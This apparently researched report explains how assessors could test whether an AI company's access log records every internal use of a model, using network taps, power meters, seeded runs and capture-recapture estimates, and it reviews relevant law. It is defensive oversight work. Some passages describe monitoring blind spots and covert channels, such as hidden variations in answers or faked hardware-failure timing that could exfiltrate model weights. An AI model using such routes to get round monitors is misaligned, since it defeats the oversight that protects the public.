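A network tap could catch the answers from a secret run even if nobody notices the computation. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device hashes the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the auditor, while the company keeps the data. The auditor later picks hashes at random. For each one, the company must produce the matching data and the request behind it, and a secure facility reruns the request to confirm the result.

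This sample comes from the cables, not the log, so it can include an answer that the log lacks. As with replayed entries, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one bad record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the share of records that are false or have no honest explanation. For a given number of checks, this chance depends heavily on *p* and not on the total amount of traffic. The table uses Cankaya and colleagues' example of 3,200 checks.

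| Hidden share of records | Chance of finding one with 3,200 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 3,000 |
| 0.008% | 23% | 37,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.3% | 3 million |

The middle row is roughly one hidden server's share of outgoing traffic at a 100,000-chip site, if that server sends out as many answers as each of the others. If someone ran the model for a week and sent out only the finished plan, their share would be far below the bottom row.

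Storage is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, under deliberately wasteful assumptions, that a 100,000-chip site would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could demonstrate it in a few months.

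The taps cover only the edge of the site, so they miss results that stay inside. A secret copy of a model could write code that other machines in the same data centre run, or produce training data for another model there. Someone in the building could also read the answers from a screen. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their taps don't directly prevent hidden work and only make it harder to get the results out.

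Most researchers at an AI company work outside the data centre, which helps the auditor. When the researcher in the earlier example pasted a contract into a research machine, the summary probably came back over a cable at the edge of the site. But the design assumes that most outgoing traffic is answers to customers, which a facility can rerun. Research clusters also send out charts, code and the contents of people's terminal windows, much of which would be hard to reproduce exactly. An auditor would have to read a sample of this traffic or limit how much can leave.

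Permitted traffic can also carry small hidden messages. In the worst case, tiny variations in the answers from a 200,000-chip site could carry 40 megabits a second, enough to secretly send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Even the timing of faked hardware failures could carry about 1,000 bits a day, or roughly 20 words.

Taps inside the data centre would cover more, but a link between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. Baker and colleagues therefore expect such taps to record only random samples or to process the data immediately. A hidden copy of a model that fits on one server would also exchange most of its data within that server, where taps are hardest to install.

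However, loading a large model from central storage produces a very large flow of data, even if the data is encrypted. A tap on the storage system's cables could therefore count these loads, and an auditor could compare that count with the key broker's. The tap would miss weights already on a server's own disk. None of these papers has tested the idea, but counting loads needs much less storage than recording the data itself.

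### What each sensor could find

The sizes in the table assume a site with 100,000 chips.

| Sensor | Unlogged use it could expose | Smallest size | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy meter for the site | Heavy computation of any kind | About 5,900 chips, under the strictest conditions | Extrapolation from single A100s |
| Fast power meter for the site | Many chips training one model together | About 20,000 chips | Simulation |
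| Energy meter on each server | Any heavy use of a server reported as idle | One server | Power draw of idle and busy A100s |
| Current probe on each chip | Training, and perhaps other work unlike the declared work | A few seconds on one chip | Experiments on one H200 with a small model |
| Taps at the edge of the site | Answers sent outside | 0.1% of records, with 3,200 checks | Calculation for a device nobody has built |
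| Tap on the weight storage | Loading a large model from central storage | One load | Untested idea |

An auditor who can afford only one kind of sensor should probably start with a meter on each server. These meters use ordinary technology and can expose a hidden copy of the model on a machine that is supposed to be idle, whether the copy is being trained or answering questions. They help much less on a research server that is busy with declared work most of the day. If a plotter runs the model there in small amounts and reads the answers inside the building, none of the sensors discussed here is likely to reveal it.

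## Testing a claim that the log is complete

An assessor will rarely find a sensor on every server, and each kind of evidence misses some kinds of use, so a sound test combines several kinds of evidence. The assessor defines exactly what the company claims, compares the log with other records, tries the routes to the models, questions the staff, and then reports what the results support.

### Fix the claim

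"We log internal use of our models" is too vague to test, because almost no finding would contradict it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that assessors try to verify or falsify specific claims that a developer has made. For an access log, the company should write its claim down before the test starts, and a named executive should sign it. A testable version might read:

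> For the period from 1 January to 31 March 2027, the access log has an entry for every request to model A and its registered derivatives on the seven routes in the company's inventory. Each reinforcement learning run has one entry, with transcripts. Two approved exceptions account for at most 768 unlogged chip-hours. The company measures coverage in chip-hours.

One unlogged request on a listed route would disprove the claim that the log is complete. A company that expects occasional faults can instead claim that the log covers 99.9% of chip-hours, which is weaker but more likely to be true.

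Part of the period tested should fall before the company knew about the test, so that nobody had a reason to tidy the records. Some records won't reach back that far, because cluster software often deletes them quickly. On the first day, the assessor should ask the company to keep records for longer.

### Trace from other records to the log

The assessor next takes records that the logging software didn't write and looks for the matching log entries. Starting with the log entries and looking for matching records would test only whether the entries are genuine.

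| Starting record | What the log should contain | Innocent reason for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler job on machines that can hold the model | Entries from those machines during the job | The job ran other software |
| Read of a weight file | Use of that checkpoint soon afterwards | A backup program read the file |
| Key release | A numbered series of entries from that software image | The machine crashed before it answered anything |
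| Approval of temporary access to the weights | Use of that checkpoint by that person | The person never used the access |

Each record should come directly from whoever runs the system that produced it, because a copy that passed through the logging team could be missing jobs. The assessor also needs to confirm that the system was recording throughout the period.

Software can match most of the records, leaving the rest for people to examine. Suppose the scheduler lists 40,000 jobs and the software can't match 4,000 of them. The assessor picks 300 of those at random and finds that three ran the model without a log entry and the other 297 never used the weights. That suggests about 40 of the 4,000 jobs ran the model unlogged, with a 95% range of about 8 to 115. If all three came from the same script, the assessor can search for that script and probably replace the estimate with a count. The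 script may also be a route that belongs in the inventory.

### Look for missing numbers and silences

If each software image numbers its entries, gaps are easy to find. If entry 41,260 directly follows entry 41,207, then 52 entries are missing. The log is incomplete whether a network fault lost them or somebody deleted them.

The assessor can't tell from entry numbers that a machine stopped logging if it later resumed with the next number. The assessor should therefore also look for periods with no entries, which are obvious if the image writes regular entries even when idle. On other routes, the assessor can estimate how unusual an empty period is. If requests arrive at random at an average of λ an hour, the chance of none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). About one hour in 20 will be empty at an average of three requests an hour, but only about one in 500 million at an average of 20. Traffic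 falls at night, so the assessor should compare an empty hour at 3 a.m. with the same hour on other days.

A maintenance record can explain a gap in a server's log, but it is weak evidence if the server's administrator wrote it afterwards. Power meter readings are better evidence, because a server that drew as much power as a busy one throughout the gap was computing something.

### Make seeded runs

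A seeded run is a use of the model that a tester makes to see whether the log records it. The tester uses an ordinary staff account and the usual tools, and puts a random phrase in the input so that the entry is easy to find. The tester lists the time, machine and checkpoint of each planned run. Giving an independent director a hash of that list before the first run prevents anyone from quietly dropping awkward results later.

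The team that keeps the log must not know which runs are tests, or it could take special care with them. One senior person outside the team should know, in case a test sets off an alarm. The runs should vary as much as real use does and include batch jobs, images, adapters and work at odd hours. The tester should also try routes that the company says it has closed, and each attempt should be refused and recorded.

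If the log misses a share *p* of runs, the chance that all *n* seeded runs appear in it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 runs, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if all 300 appear, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. If all *n* appear, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

| Seeded runs | Upper limit on the miss rate if the log has them all | Upper limit if it lacks one |
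|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

These limits apply to whatever the tester sampled. If the tester spreads 300 runs over seven routes, each route gets about 43, and the limit for any single route is nearly 7%. Reaching a 1% limit for every route takes 300 runs per route, or 2,100 in total.

It also matters whether a tester distributes runs by requests or by chip-hours. In the earlier example of one developer's week, research machines handled 1% of requests but used 20% of the chip-hours. If the tester placed 300 runs in proportion to requests, about three would land on those machines, with a 5% chance that none would. If the tester placed them in proportion to chip-hours, about 60 would land there.

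Seeded runs are also unlikely to catch short gaps. If someone switches off the log for 43 minutes in a 90-day period, there is only about a 10% chance that at least one of 300 randomly timed runs falls in that gap. The search for silences is much more likely to find it.

Most importantly, the tester can place runs only on routes that somebody has listed. Let *u* be the share of all use that takes place on unlisted routes with no log, and *m* the miss rate on the listed ones. The log then misses

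*u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*

of all use. The 300 runs put a limit on *m* but carry no information about *u*. If a forgotten cluster accounts for 20% of use, the log misses at least 20%, and all 300 seeded runs can still appear in it. Making 3,000 runs wouldn't change that.

### Estimate what two searches missed

A search for traces can find runs on an unlisted route if those runs leave any. The overlap between two independent searches can also be used to roughly estimate how many runs both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

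Suppose one team compares scheduler records with the log and finds 60 unlogged runs. A second team compares each server's power readings with the log, without seeing the first team's results, and finds 40. The two lists have 24 runs in common. The second team therefore found 24 of the first team's 60, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all unlogged runs, the total is

60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100

Together the teams found 76 different runs, so about 24 remain to be found. With numbers this small, the 95% range for the total is roughly 80 to 120.

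The calculation assumes that a run found by one team is no more likely than any other run to be found by the other. In practice, a long run on many chips stands out in every record. Suppose there are 250 unlogged runs, of which 50 are long and 200 are short, and each team finds 80% of the long ones and 10% of the short ones. Each team then finds 60 runs, with 34 in common, and the formula gives 106, less than half the true number.

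The estimate leaves out runs that neither search could have found, which might include those on a partner's machines or on a private server with no scheduler or meter. It can be too high if the two searches tend to find different kinds of run. But the searches seem more likely to miss the same kinds, so an assessor should normally treat the estimate as a minimum.

Anthropic's two searches for break-ins illustrate the danger, because both relied on stored transcripts and would have missed any incident in a run that left no transcript. The first found three incidents and the second found the same three plus one more. The formula therefore estimates a total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean that none remain to be found.

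### Ask the people who run the models

An assessor will learn more by asking a researcher to show how they last loaded a checkpoint, or to describe what they did when the gateway was last down, than by asking whether the log is complete, which invites a simple yes. Evaluators, contractors, engineers who handle night-time failures and people who have recently left are also worth asking. The assessor then checks whether the inventory includes every route they describe.

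Many people with an unlisted route will have set it up for convenience, and they may keep quiet to avoid trouble. The company can promise not to punish anyone who reports their own route by a certain date.

Someone who suspects an executive needs a reporting channel that the executive can't read. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to offer an anonymous channel. Officers and directors see the reports at least quarterly, except those that accuse them. But the channel is for employees whose job involves the risk of serious safety incidents, so it might not cover a researcher who finds a forgotten checkpoint. The employee must also believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or breaking the law. An unlisted route to a model would rarely meet that test by itself, unless the company had promised complete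 logging in the safety framework that the law requires it to follow.

The assessor should therefore run a separate channel through which both staff and contractors can report to the assessor and an independent director.

### State the result with its limits

An honest statement might read:

> The assessor tested the access log for model A and its registered derivatives from 1 January to 31 March 2027. The assessor made 300 seeded runs at random times on each of the seven routes listed in the inventory, and the log recorded all of them. For each route taken separately, this means with 95% confidence that the log missed less than about 1% of comparable runs. Two searches of other records found 76 unlogged runs on two routes missing from the inventory. The overlap between the searches suggests a total of about 100, which the assessor regards as a minimum because both searches could have missed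 the same runs. The assessor did not examine machines run by cloud partners, or copies of the weights made before the company began to encrypt them. The tests would not reliably detect a person who ran the model briefly on a server that was busy with other work. The assessor concludes that logging on the seven listed routes worked well in this period, but that the evidence does not support a claim that the log records every use of the model.

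"No evidence of unlogged use" would be a poor substitute for the last paragraph, because an assessor who had barely checked could write the same thing.

The statement should also have an expiry date, because a new cluster can create a new route at any time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. But it also cites an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual tests. A company could instead match records automatically and make three or four seeded runs a day, or about 300 a quarter.

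### Who can do the test

No assessor has both easy access and full independence.

| Assessor | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Original records from every system, and a direct line to independent directors | Its members work for the company they are testing |
| Outside evaluators | Staff accounts for seeded runs, records that most staff can't see, and freedom to publish the result | The company may pay them and limit what they publish |
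| Government inspectors | Legal power to demand records and enter data centres, and enough technical staff | Officials may want to use the model secretly themselves |

Internal audit is the easiest place to start. Gomez and colleagues class logging and access controls as system-level matters, which ordinary IT auditors already know how to examine. They favour a mixed team, in which the company's chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and the most sensitive material can stay with the internal auditors. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR relied mainly on the company's answers about detailed assumptions, without inspecting the sensitive evidence directly. The company's answers wouldn't be enough to test a log, because the company itself may not know about the missing runs.

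Outsiders have recently gained much better access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with ongoing access like an employee's who would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

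An employee's access is ideal for seeded runs, which should look like an employee's work. It is less suitable for tracing, because few employees can see every cluster's scheduler, the key broker's records and the cloud provider's bills. The agreement with the evaluators has to grant access to these separately. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report.

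What evaluators are asked to look for also matters. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that risk depends partly on procedures, such as whether a company's monitors cover all deployments. This reasoning extends naturally to access logs. But Apollo's principles for this work concern models that secretly work against their developers, and an evaluator asked to look only for such models might not look for people who secretly use an obedient one.

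The conflict of interest created by payment is harder to remove. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, but Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

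Government inspectors wouldn't depend on the company for their fees, and they could make it hand over records. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points to US nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives. However, a government could itself take part in an illegitimate seizure of power. It would be safer if inspectors ran the test jointly with an outside evaluator and, by default, saw times, accounts and chip-hours but not the content of requests.

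### What the law requires in late 2026

The main laws on frontier AI call for companies to assess the risks of internal use and report on them, but none of the provisions that Kwon and Casper examine requires companies to record each use.

California's SB 53 comes closest to the subject. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a very large model must publish a framework that covers, among other things, the risks from internal use. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The only records the law requires developers to keep are the unredacted versions of documents they publish with redactions, for five years.

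The law's definition of catastrophic risk may also leave out the danger that an access log is meant to expose. It covers expert help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. It might not cover an executive personally directing a model while planning to seize power.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires much the same summaries of internal risk as California does, but gives companies 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a serious incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator can consider additional reporting requirements, which might let it ask for coverage figures, though the Act doesn't explicitly require companies to keep a log.

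Both states dropped stronger checks from their final laws. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York removed third-party audits and whistleblower protections from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Kwon and Casper note that neither law gives regulators a way to verify the summaries they receive.

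Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to submit detailed reports on the model when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper think most models in regular internal use would fall under the EU rules, but for systems that stay inside the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of its safety processes. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies also agree under the Code to assign responsibility for checking those processes, and the results go to the board or a similar body. A board could order a test of the access log as part of these checks.

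Kwon and Casper list continuous logging as an option for future rules, but their examples of what to log are system changes, evaluations and incident reports, not each use of the model.

Existing laws give an assessor some leverage. California and New York both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk or follows its own framework. California's fines go up to $1 million per violation, and New York's up to $3 million for repeat violations. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A company that put complete logging in its framework would therefore have a legal reason to test its logging first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that companies report indicators of insider threats mainly to regulators, in confidence, and companies could report the results of seeded runs the same way.

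Voluntary commitments go further than the law on outside checks. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should include embedded evaluators, testing and auditing, risk assessments and limits on the pace of development. A legal requirement would make it harder for a chief executive to remove the evaluators. For the requirement to be useful for access logs, lawmakers would have to give evaluators the right to make unannounced seeded runs and to collect records directly from the systems that produce them.
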